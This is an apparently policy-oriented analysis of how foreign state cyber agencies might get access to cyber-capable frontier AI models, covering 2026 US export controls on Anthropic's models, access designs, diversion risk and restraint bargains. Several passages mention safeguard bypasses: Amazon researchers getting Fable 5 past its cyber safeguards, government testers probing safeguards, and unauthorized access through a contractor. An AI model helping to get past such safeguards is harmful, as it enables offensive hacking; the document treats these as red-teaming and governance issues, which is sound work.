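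A software flaw is harder to track than a missile because it has no serial number, takes up no storage space, and remains available after an analyst uses it or tells a colleague about it. An inspector visiting a national cyber agency could count the hardware keys, compare the list of approved users with the staff on duty, and check that the model ran only on the agreed machines, but she could not determine what the analysts knew. A developer that hosts the model can do most of these checks remotely, so a visit would mainly add the staff list and the layout of the building.

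Once a software maker patches a flaw and users install the patch, every copy of the information about that flaw loses most of its value, including copies that nobody knew about. An exporter has no equivalent way to disable a missing missile. A deadline for telling the maker about flaws would therefore do more than any inspection, though only for flaws that the agency admits to having found.

### Who paid when the vetting failed

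The people harmed usually had no part in the deal. After the 2012 leak, Windows users who had not yet installed the patch were exposed, while DPTech lost its membership. The people whom governments hacked with Pegasus received nothing from the WhatsApp verdict, because the $445,000 compensated WhatsApp for its own costs. NSO faced greater consequences than most suppliers do, through the lawsuit and its listing, but only years after the first documented abuse. The government agencies that chose the targets mostly lost access to a product, if they lost anything. NSO says it disconnected five customers, far fewer than the number of countries where researchers had found victims.

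Tighter rules from a supplier or government also burden legitimate users. Microsoft's 2025 restriction delays protection for the customers of Chinese security firms, most of whom were not involved in the SharePoint attacks. The 2015 American proposal, meant to prevent abuses by governments, would have made researchers apply for licenses.

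## Who decides which governments qualify?

American developers choose which foreign governments to offer their models to, and the US government can overrule them. It did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. ENISA was negotiating for access to Mythos at the time and did not start testing it until about September. The United States has not published a list of governments that may receive such models, and developers, officials and legislators disagree about how to choose those governments.

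### From the executive order to the reversal

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong cyber safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

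According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American defenders who used Mythos 5.

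Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

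The bypass doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately given to vetted partners with fewer safeguards. Hoefer (2026) mentions another possible reason in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. A news report based on a single source said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company.

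On June 26 the department allowed some American organizations to regain access to Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which lifted the license requirement for a list of named entities, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. An unnamed source in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. Four days later, a second letter ended the requirement for both models.

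| Date | What the government did | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Nothing; Anthropic released the models | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12 | Barred foreign nationals | No customers, according to Anthropic | No customers |
| June 26 | Exempted listed American organizations | More than 100 American companies and institutions | No customers |
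| June 30 | Ended the controls | Approved American organizations | The public, from July 1 |
| September 10 | Nothing announced | ENISA as well | The public |

In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, Harris and Cho give the same dates for the controls. They wrote after late September but still said the department had "reportedly" imposed them.

### How export law reached a hosted model

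Export controls usually apply when something leaves the country. American law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign national. If a German engineer in California reads a controlled design, the law treats it as an export to Germany. Under the June order, her employer would have needed a license to let her use Mythos 5, so the order also applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

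*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export powers against a particular frontier model. It also warns that the controls could cover indirect use, so a company whose internal tool passes requests to a controlled model might need a license for every foreign employee who uses the tool.

The government did not publish its June 12 letter. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the most specific account of the letter's legal basis, though Heal Security is a minor security site. It cites two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the department require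 a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The second provision fits press reports that officials were worried about such users in China and Russia. But the order covered all foreign nationals, so even a British safety tester needed a license.

BIS, the department's export-control agency, acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company it needs a license for a particular item. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to approve these letters, although they review ordinary license applications. He confirmed there had been no interagency review. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risks itself.

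It is debatable whether export law covers a hosted model. Reddie points out that the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on American servers, and only access to its abilities crosses the border. BIS has said that running penetration-testing software from an American server is not an export. Modern Action's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reports that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to the activities that export law regulates. The bill suggests that some legislators think the present law doesn't clearly cover it. Anthropic complied with the order and the government withdrew it within three weeks, so no court decided the question.

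A foreign agency can't tell from the regulations whether it can rely on a model. An official could send another letter the same day he decides to, without consulting the State Department, which would normally handle relations with the agency's country.

### What ENISA lost

ENISA did not yet have the model, so it lost time. Anthropic had offered access about two weeks before the order, and the two sides were still negotiating terms when the order came. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the EU had negotiated an agreement in early June, but ENISA's spokesperson said at the time that the conditions were still open.

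Anthropic and ENISA kept a June 18 meeting they had arranged before the order. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the talks had shifted toward finding a form of access that would comply with the US rules.

The ban lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited more than three months for access. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for Glasswing partners other than the approved American organizations, including international partners. Ten weeks later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said how much of that time was spent settling the unfinished terms and how much was spent waiting for the US government. Some delay was likely even without the order.

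OpenAI's models made the delay less serious. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra by September 10. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to companies only in Daybreak Red, its higher tier, so ENISA probably has access at that level. A second supplier protects an agency against a dispute between Washington and one company, but OpenAI is also American, so it wouldn't protect ENISA against an order covering all American cyber models.

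Accounts differ on what happened to Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic gave its first partners in April. Reddie writes that Anthropic restricted its tools for all users. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some early users kept Mythos Preview. Two firms, including the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed this. The second account fits better with Anthropic's statement that the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is unclear why only some users kept the older version, or whether they included any government outside the United States.

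European officials objected mostly to being treated as a risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

### The NSA and the customers for GPT-5.6

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 23 that parts of the American agency had lost Mythos 5 too. That headline links the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the story also ran under one that linked it to White House limits. The order against foreign nationals wouldn't by itself have cut off the NSA's American staff, but Anthropic responded by shutting the model down for everyone, which could have. Any parts of the agency that kept access may have been running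 the model on a classified network, where Anthropic says it can't switch its models off.

In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, labeled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Harris and Cho report that a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations in August. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, so the department can continue removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

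The two disputes make it hard to speak of a single American decision. In late June, Commerce was deciding which companies it trusted with Mythos 5 while the Defense Department was trying to get rid of the model's supplier. A foreign agency seeking US approval might get different answers from different departments.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. DW also reports a request to limit the model to vetted partners. Neither report says whether officials reviewed customers individually or approved a list, or whether the approved partners included any foreign government. OpenAI complied but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

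The restriction didn't keep foreign defenders out for long. CERT Polska used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find flaws in MikroTik products, which MikroTik fixed in early September. By then, either the restriction had ended or the government had accepted a Polish agency as a partner.

### The rules since July

Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, and that the June executive order was the framework for now. That framework is voluntary, and Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that if a company ignored the framework, BIS could restrict who gets its models, and that developers now knew this. A developer that takes this as a warning may ask for approval before supplying a foreign agency, even though no published rule requires it.

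Anthropic's conduct since then would fit such an unwritten requirement. It released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners only, and neither ENISA nor AISI received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organizations but declined to submit it to AISI. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Financial Times attributes the decision to Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the US government asked for it.

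*Anthropic Mythos Model*, from the trade publication TeckNexus, claims that the White House controls who gets Mythos outside the United States and that the Commission was told to seek American permission first. No official statement confirms this. But Anthropic has acknowledged coordinating with the US government over its international partners, and it reviews applications for its highest access tier with the government case by case.

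OpenAI's experience is evidence against a general approval rule. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, even though OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cyber risk. An approval process may have existed and worked quickly, or the government may have been stricter with Anthropic because of its other disputes with the company. Officials haven't explained the difference.

### Leaving the choice to developers

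The government has shown that it can block a foreign customer, and a developer can usually decline to supply one, so in practice both already have a veto. The dispute is about who should decide first, what standard should apply, and whether other countries should have a say.

OpenAI comes closest to arguing that developers should choose. It wants access to rest on objective criteria such as identity checks, and it objected to government approval of its GPT-5.6 customers. A developer knows what its model can do, can adjust its access criteria with each release, and can often detect misuse by customers in its logs. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI offered its models to European agencies while the Commission was still waiting for anything from Anthropic, and CERT Polska found flaws that attackers were about to exploit.

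Reddie is skeptical because companies that control access become gatekeepers for strategically important technology, and their commercial interests don't always match the public's. A developer gains customers and influence by approving a government, but it has no intelligence service to warn it that a ministry's new "research unit" breaks into foreign networks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published criteria for choosing between states, so a government they reject can't tell whether it failed to meet a standard or had too little to offer.

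### Leaving it to the home government

Kessler defended the government's right to decide based on its own assessment of a model's risks. Governments know much more than companies about other states' hacking units, and they can impose the same decision on every developer under their jurisdiction. Without a common decision, a state that Anthropic turned down could apply to OpenAI.

The best argument for acting early is that a capability can't be taken back once it has spread. Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government could use. An incremental-risk test measures what a model adds to what an adversary can already do. It avoids pointless restrictions, but officials who wait for proof may act too late. A capability-based test checks only whether the model has a sensitive ability. It is simpler to administer but would cover nearly every frontier model.

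Under the incremental-risk test, an established intelligence power might qualify more easily than a small state with a new offensive unit. A capability-based test would put every foreign agency in the same position, even ENISA, which has no offensive unit. The government has not said which test it used in June. Hoefer doubts that its agencies know enough about rival models to apply the incremental-risk test well.

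Critics in Congress objected mainly to the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the government's changes of course confuse markets and put off investors. These changes may harm defenders more, because an agency that has trained its analysts on one model and built its tools around it can't easily switch in the middle of an attack. The German Marshall Fund argues that the benefit to defenders depends on reliable, uninterrupted access.

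The American government also has a conflict of interest. Its intelligence agencies exploit flaws in foreign networks, and a foreign defender with a good model might fix the ones they are using. A refusal on national security grounds could be sincere and still serve that interest, and nobody outside the government could tell whether that interest had influenced the decision.

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The statement was about the release of models, but the same standard could apply to the choice of foreign customers. Under it, officials would publish their reasons for refusing an agency and have to defend them if the agency or the developer appealed.

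### Deciding together

The June executive order points toward joint decisions, since developers and officials are meant to identify trusted partners together. Anthropic appears to work this way with its international partners. The developer could judge whether an agency is technically able to use a model safely, and officials could judge what the rest of that state might do with the results. An agency would need approval from both.

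The drawback of requiring approval from both the company and the US government is that neither has to answer for a refusal. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, and three months later it could not get Mythos 5.1. Britain doesn't know whether to take that up with Anthropic or with Washington. Two approvals also take longer than one, and the company has less say than the government if the government can send an is-informed letter to any company that disagrees with it.

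### A list that several countries keep

Fourth, several countries could agree on a list of approved agencies or on criteria for admitting them. No developer or government appears to have proposed this publicly. Virkkunen called powerful AI models "a shared global challenge" and asked for cooperation, but did not suggest a list. The Commission's planned Blueprint for structured access would set criteria for European recipients, but developers could ignore it, and it would not cover agencies in countries such as Japan or Kenya.

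A shared list would make access more predictable. An agency would know in advance what it had to show, and it would be less likely to lose access because one government had a dispute with a company or a country. Developers would not each have to investigate the same agency, and a state left off the list could see which condition it had failed to meet.

Countries would probably need years to agree on a list. The Wassenaar states adopted their controls on intrusion software in 2013 and didn't correct the wording until 2017, whereas Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within five months. The list would also work only as long as the United States respected it, because the Commerce Department could still block a listed agency.

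The members would also have to agree on what disqualifies an agency. A sensible condition would be that no law or internal procedure lets its government keep software flaws secret for intelligence work. ENISA could probably meet that condition. Britain, Canada and Australia would expect to help write the list, but their defenders work within signals-intelligence agencies whose published rules allow them to keep flaws secret for that purpose.

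## Which forms of access would suit a state agency?

If a state's skilled defenders work for an intelligence service, a developer can still help the state by changing who operates the model and who receives the results. It could give the account to a civil agency, a national AI institute or an alliance body. A security vendor could use the model on the state's behalf, or the company that runs the model could do the testing itself.

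Searching a state's systems for vulnerabilities can produce two kinds of sensitive finding. Product flaws are mistakes in software that other countries also run, so the state's own hackers could use them abroad. Local weaknesses, such as a default password on a server, exist only in that state's networks and would be useful to foreign spies. If outsiders do the search, the state's hackers are less likely to get the product flaws, but the outsiders learn the local weaknesses.

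| Design | Who types the prompts | Who sees the outputs | Who holds the logs | What the state must disclose | How a finding could reach an offensive unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil agency's own account | The agency's analysts | The agency | The developer, or the agency under zero data retention | Its users, and the code it examines if the developer keeps logs | The agency shares it, or an analyst changes jobs |
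| National AI institute | The institute's testers | The institute and officials it briefs | The institute, possibly the developer | Almost nothing about its own networks | The institute lets an intelligence service use the model |
| Alliance body | The body's staff | The staff, then member states | The developer or the alliance body | Weaknesses in shared networks, to its allies | A member state keeps a flaw that the body shared |
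| Security vendor | The vendor's staff | The vendor; the state gets a report | The vendor and the developer | Its systems, to the vendor | The state passes on the report |
| Testing by the model's operator | The operator's staff | The operator; the state gets a report | The operator | Its systems or a copy of them | The state passes on the report, or the operator's own government obtains the flaw |

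### A civil agency with its own account

OpenAI already supplies civil agencies such as France's ANSSI directly. It requires customers to use only the workspace and project named in their approval and forbids them to extend access to third parties, so an intelligence service in the same country would need its own approval. These rules cover the account but not what analysts learn from using it, and a law like Poland's can oblige analysts to exchange information with military and intelligence colleagues.

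The government body that makes the agreement may not be the only user. In September, OpenAI announced that it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to give Ukrainian teams tools for finding and fixing flaws. Ukraine's incident-response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector, so the program would achieve little if only ministry staff could use the tools. But each additional team makes it harder for OpenAI to track who learns about the flaws that the tools find.

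Some states have no civil agency with the right skills. Axios reported in June that OpenAI said it had partnerships with countries including Australia and Canada, but not which bodies were involved. Both countries' national cyber defenders belong to signals-intelligence agencies. In such a state, a civil ministry could hold the account and share the work with the defenders.

Britain has a joint body of this kind, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC runs with the science ministry. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes it as leading the government's trials of frontier AI in cyber defense. Its staff used such models in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector IT, all since patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government had a strong reason to fix the flaws because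 they were in its own systems. However, any NCSC staff who took part still work for GCHQ.

Direct access also makes the agency dependent on a foreign supplier. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that defenders will need these tools, but that government use would require the tools to process source code and system schematics regularly. *Daybreak Red*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists only one region for GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Ohio, so a European agency using the model through AWS would send its prompts to the United States.

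### A national AI institute

An institute such as Britain's AISI tests models on simulated networks, often with the cyber safeguards switched off, so it learns a lot about the model and reveals very little about the state's systems. This form of access becomes risky when other bodies can get the model through the institute.

In April 2026, Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* described talks about giving British firms, especially banks and other financial companies, supervised access through the AI Security Institute. The same month, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use Mythos through the institute. The NSA's closest British counterpart is GCHQ, which contains the NCSC, so the report may mean only that British defenders had access.

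AISI and GCHQ also have ordinary reasons to work together. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AISI built its harder test networks in consultation with the NCSC. That makes the tests more realistic, and no public evidence suggests that GCHQ's operators have gained from the consultation.

An institute may hold information that is more useful to attackers than any single flaw. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers non-public versions of its systems, internal security information and data on its safeguards, and that the researchers had tried to get around those safeguards. An offensive unit with the results of those attempts might use the public model as if it had trusted access. A developer could reduce the risk by forbidding the institute to lend out the model or to share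 bypass methods with anyone but the developer.

The route can also close without warning. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting such models. By October 12, AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A country that relied on its institute for both safety testing and network defense could lose both at once.

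### An alliance body

No single member commands NATO's communications agency, NCIA, so a national offensive unit can't order it to hand over a flaw. Small members also benefit from the agency's experts, whom they could not afford to hire themselves.

When the agency finds a flaw in a commercial product that its 32 members probably also use, they would want a warning, but any of them could exploit the flaw before a patch exists. The agency can avoid most of this risk by telling the maker first and sending members only instructions for temporary protection, such as which service to switch off. Even those instructions give a skilled team a hint about where to look for the flaw.

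ENISA and CERT-EU's review of 27 software projects is probably a better model than a military agency's work, because they reported their findings to the software's maintainers. ENISA also has no offensive unit. But its staff, like NATO's, may have worked for national services and may return to them.

### A security vendor

In OpenAI's partner program, the vendors keep direct access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. A state that hires a vendor gets only the results.

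If a vendor runs the model and sends the agency only a report, the report's contents determine what the state can pass to its hackers. An instruction to install version 7.2 on nine servers is of little use to an offensive unit if that version is already public. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw would be as useful to the unit as access to the model. A contract could require the vendor to send exploits only to the software's maker.

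A state can choose from a growing number of services. Partners had announced more than 35 by early September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). The 16 vendors that OpenAI features are mostly American, with a few from countries such as Britain, Israel and Japan. Each vendor is subject to its own government's laws, so a state that hires one should ask what that government could compel the vendor to hand over.

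Intermediaries can also lose control of the model. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that unauthorized users accessed Mythos through a contractor. A vendor that serves several governments would also be an attractive target because it would hold a list of each government's weaknesses.

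### Testing by the model's operator

This design comes from Deny by Default, the strictest approach that the 2025 researchers proposed. They called the design Scheme D, or "high-capability adversarial testing as a service". The operator uses the model to imitate an attack by a top hacking state, then tells the client what it found. It might share only redacted lessons to avoid revealing its methods.

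Human experts need weeks or months for such an exercise, and few people can do it. The model is now cheap to run, judging by AISI's Zero Energy test. Most of the money would go to the people who agree on limits with the client, watch the test and stop it if it threatens a working system. Researchers warned in 2025 that a developer might charge more than the organizations most in need could pay.

A government could also be the operator, but clients might fear that it would exploit the flaws it found. A foreign state would have a similar worry about an American company, since American agencies might obtain the results. This design makes it harder for the client's offensive unit to learn of the flaws but easier for the operator's government to do so.

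Developers already do a lighter version of this with publicly available software. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two linked flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. It said Google had issued a fix for the V8 flaws after OpenAI reported them. A state could ask a developer to examine a particular product in the same way. The developer would test its own copy and report any flaws to the product's maker, and the state would disclose only its interest in the product. The state would be protected when the patch came out, at the same time as everyone else.

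### Scoring the designs

The scores below are judgments on a scale from 1 (very little) to 5 (a great deal). A high score is good in the first column and bad in the others. Diversion means that a finding reaches an offensive unit before the maker has fixed it.

| Design | Defensive benefit | Risk of diversion | Intrusion on the state's secrecy | Demands on a small state's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
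| Civil agency's own account | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| National AI institute | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Alliance body | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Security vendor | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Testing by the model's operator | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The civil agency's 4 for benefit depends on it having skilled analysts, as CERT Polska did. An agency with such analysts can choose what to search and use the model every day. An agency with nobody who can check a finding would score 1 or 2. A vendor brings its own analysts, so the state gets a similar benefit with fewer staff, but only for the systems it pays the vendor to examine.

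The institute scores worst on diversion because of the reported British arrangement and because its testers work without safeguards. An institute that never lent out the model would score 2. The institute's benefit is low because its tests show what an attacker could do but don't find flaws in the country's own hospitals or ministries. An alliance body also offers limited benefit to a single member because it mostly protects the alliance's own networks.

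Operator testing scores no better than using a vendor on any measure, so it makes sense mainly when the model is too dangerous to give to vendors. The scores shouldn't be added up, because states will weigh the columns differently. A country at war might accept a good deal of diversion risk in an ally to get faster patches, while a neutral country might refuse any form of access that lets an American company see its networks.

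### A power grid and one skilled team

Suppose a country of ten million people wants to know whether hackers could cut off its electricity. Its control-room software and substation equipment come from foreign manufacturers that sell the same products elsewhere. The civil cyber agency has 15 staff, none of whom can read compiled code. A team of 12 in the intelligence service can, but it also breaks into foreign networks. A thorough search would find ten flaws in the products and 30 local weaknesses.

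The danger is realistic. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview has completed AISI's Cooling Tower test, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

If the civil agency got its own account for a cyber-permissive model, it would have to borrow analysts from the team of 12. They would learn all ten product flaws and then go back to their old jobs. The agency could insist that they wait a year before returning to offensive work, but some of the flaws might still be usable then, because grid companies often install updates only during planned maintenance. The agency's own staff could use a model in the lower access tier to help find local weaknesses. Many of these are visible in settings and network diagrams, so the model could help without writing an exploit.

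A country this size may not have an institute. If it does, the institute could run a test like Cooling Tower on a simulated version of the grid, and the results might persuade ministers to pay for repairs. To examine the real software, it would need people who can read compiled code, and the only people with that skill work for the intelligence service.

A NATO member could not expect NCIA to examine its national power grid, because the agency's job is to run the alliance's networks. The EU's planned testing platform would be a better fit, since it is meant for operators of critical infrastructure as well as public authorities. But the country would still have to bring its own model account and need somebody skilled enough to use it.

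The grid company could hire the vendor directly, without involving the government. The vendor would report the ten product flaws to the manufacturers. It would tell the grid company about the 30 local weaknesses and provide temporary protections against the ten flaws. The intelligence service could still ask for the report, but would find no exploits in it.

The vendor would need to understand industrial equipment, which none of the 16 examples OpenAI features mentions. Dragos, an industrial security company, had access to Mythos Preview in June. The US government and Anthropic together review requests to attack grid equipment with Anthropic's models, so the US government would learn about any such test.

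The government could ask a developer to examine the control-room software and the most common substation devices. The developer might find the ten product flaws, and the manufacturers would hear about them before anyone in the intelligence service did. The developer would find none of the 30 local weaknesses unless the country also supplied the grid's settings or a working replica of the grid.

For this country, the vendor is the best choice, with the civil agency using a less permissive model to look for further local weaknesses. The 12 intelligence analysts could still help without an account by testing the manufacturers' published patches on spare equipment.

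The grid company might also get help directly. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services in September. Electric grid operators qualify, and a utility can use the models to review old code, rank flaws by severity and test fixes, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI started in the United States and said it intended to add partner countries within weeks. OpenAI had earlier given utilities similar help on a much smaller scale after attacks on American water systems, and the utilities' teams confirmed the fixes while the systems kept running.

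### Conditions that could be added to any design

A developer could ask the state for a list of its systems and limit the model to those. This would make it easier to notice when someone points the model at a live foreign network, but it wouldn't stop the intelligence service from studying a listed router or relay that is also used abroad. A full list would help attackers find targets, so the state could name products and versions but leave out locations and addresses.

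**Mandatory reporting** deals with product flaws more directly. The agency would have to tell the product's maker within, say, 14 days of reproducing a flaw on a clean machine. Starting the period earlier, when the model first flags a possible flaw, would send makers many false reports. The rule would need some exceptions, for example when nobody maintains the product or the agency has good reason to distrust the maker. The agency would record each exception and its reason.

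A deadline would have helped in the earlier example of Agency B, which kept six flaws for intelligence work and could hide them among 30 missing reports. If the agency had to give a written reason for every unreported flaw by a set date, an official would have to invent six false reasons. Some officials would do so, but others would refuse or ask their minister to renegotiate the terms. The rule would still miss flaws that never appear in the logs.

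Limiting access to **named staff** would let the developer or the agency see when a user moves to an offensive unit. A spy agency that won't give names could identify its staff by code instead. OpenAI already encourages customers to give each user a unique identifier, so that it can suspend one person, after review, for suspicious activity. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access temporarily. But a list of names doesn't help much in a country with a single skilled team, because the same people do both defensive and offensive work.

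**Outside audits** would check the other three conditions. Few governments would let an American company read their intelligence records, but a national overseer with security clearance could read them and tell the developer only how many flaws the agency had found with the model, how many it had reported and how many it had kept secret. The developer would have to trust that overseer, which is easier if the overseer has publicly criticized the agencies.

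### What states have accepted so far

OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published their agreements with foreign governments, so outsiders can't tell whether any state has accepted a reporting deadline, a list of systems or an audit as a condition of access. There is better public evidence for the two less intrusive conditions, a list of approved users and a limit on which systems they can ask about. OpenAI tells customers who have trouble with access to check that their user list is complete and that they own, operate or have permission to test the systems they are asking about. Government customers have probably accepted something similar, unless they negotiated exceptions. Ukraine's access is for defending civilian infrastructure, which is a broad limit on systems.

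States have agreed to report software flaws mainly under rules they wrote themselves. Britain and the United States say they normally tell makers about flaws, but their own officials decide on the exceptions. CERT Polska reported the six MikroTik flaws it found, but no public document says whether OpenAI required it to.

Audit by a national overseer is also established, at least in Britain, where the Investigatory Powers Commissioner checks GCHQ's equities process. Foreign inspection is less common, but governments that receive American Stinger and Javelin missiles let American staff check the serial numbers. Members of Microsoft's source code program also agree to read some code only at secure centers. With both the missiles and the source code, the supplier controls something the state wants and can monitor it without reading the state's secrets.

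## Could access be offered in return for restraint on frontier AI?

A state could promise not to build frontier AI models, or let inspectors check what it is training, and get help with cyber defense in return. No government or developer appears to have offered this publicly. Researchers have proposed similar bargains, but the reward is usually chips, trade or general AI services. Offering cyber defense alone would probably lead to little restraint, because most of the states that would accept could not build a frontier model anyway.

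### What researchers have proposed

The proposals borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their facilities. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests a similar "Grand Bargain" for AI. The United States might lead an alliance whose members commit to safe development and keep high-risk models from non-members in return for a share of AI's benefits.

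Dennis and colleagues discuss cyber defense under a separate heading, where they argue that sharing defensive AI tools could also protect the country that shares them by stopping attacks that would otherwise spread across borders. This benefit is a reason to share the tools even with a state that promises nothing in return.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the strictest limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, a level some 2025 models had already passed, and monitors runs above 10^22. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end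 Nvidia chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The agreement would encourage other states to join by offering them "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". "Security" could include cyber defense, but it could equally mean military protection.

Two other papers describe plans that rely on trade restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to states that fail international safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan in which an international body would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

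| Proposal | What the state accepts | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Safety standards and limits on spreading high-risk models | A share of AI's benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research, with monitoring of chips | "Security" and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Secure Chips Agreement | International safeguards | The most advanced chips |
| Certification of states | International standards and trade restrictions | Trade in AI products with other certified states |

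China Books Review's *Before parity* makes a proposal for the United States and China that is closer to cyber defense. It recommends a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a defined capability threshold. The United States would observe this period now, and China would promise to do the same if its models took the lead. Defenders would gain time without either country having to give the other a model.

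So far the US government has asked for things other than restraint in return for AI. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes an American initiative that offers allies a part in US software and AI infrastructure in exchange for chip manufacturing, critical minerals and advanced production. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests that other countries could offer AI companies public data, energy or preferential treatment. A state with any of these assets might get access without promising restraint.

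### What the offer is worth to a state

A cyber-permissive model can be very useful to a skilled agency, as CERT Polska's work on MikroTik's routers showed. But France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine already have access to OpenAI's models, and the published terms don't tie that access to their AI policies. A government that had to limit its AI industry to get the same access would reasonably ask why its neighbors did not have to.

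States also benefit when others use their access to find flaws that then get patched, as China Books Review points out about China. But a state can't rely on others to search its own networks, or to search products that only a few countries use.

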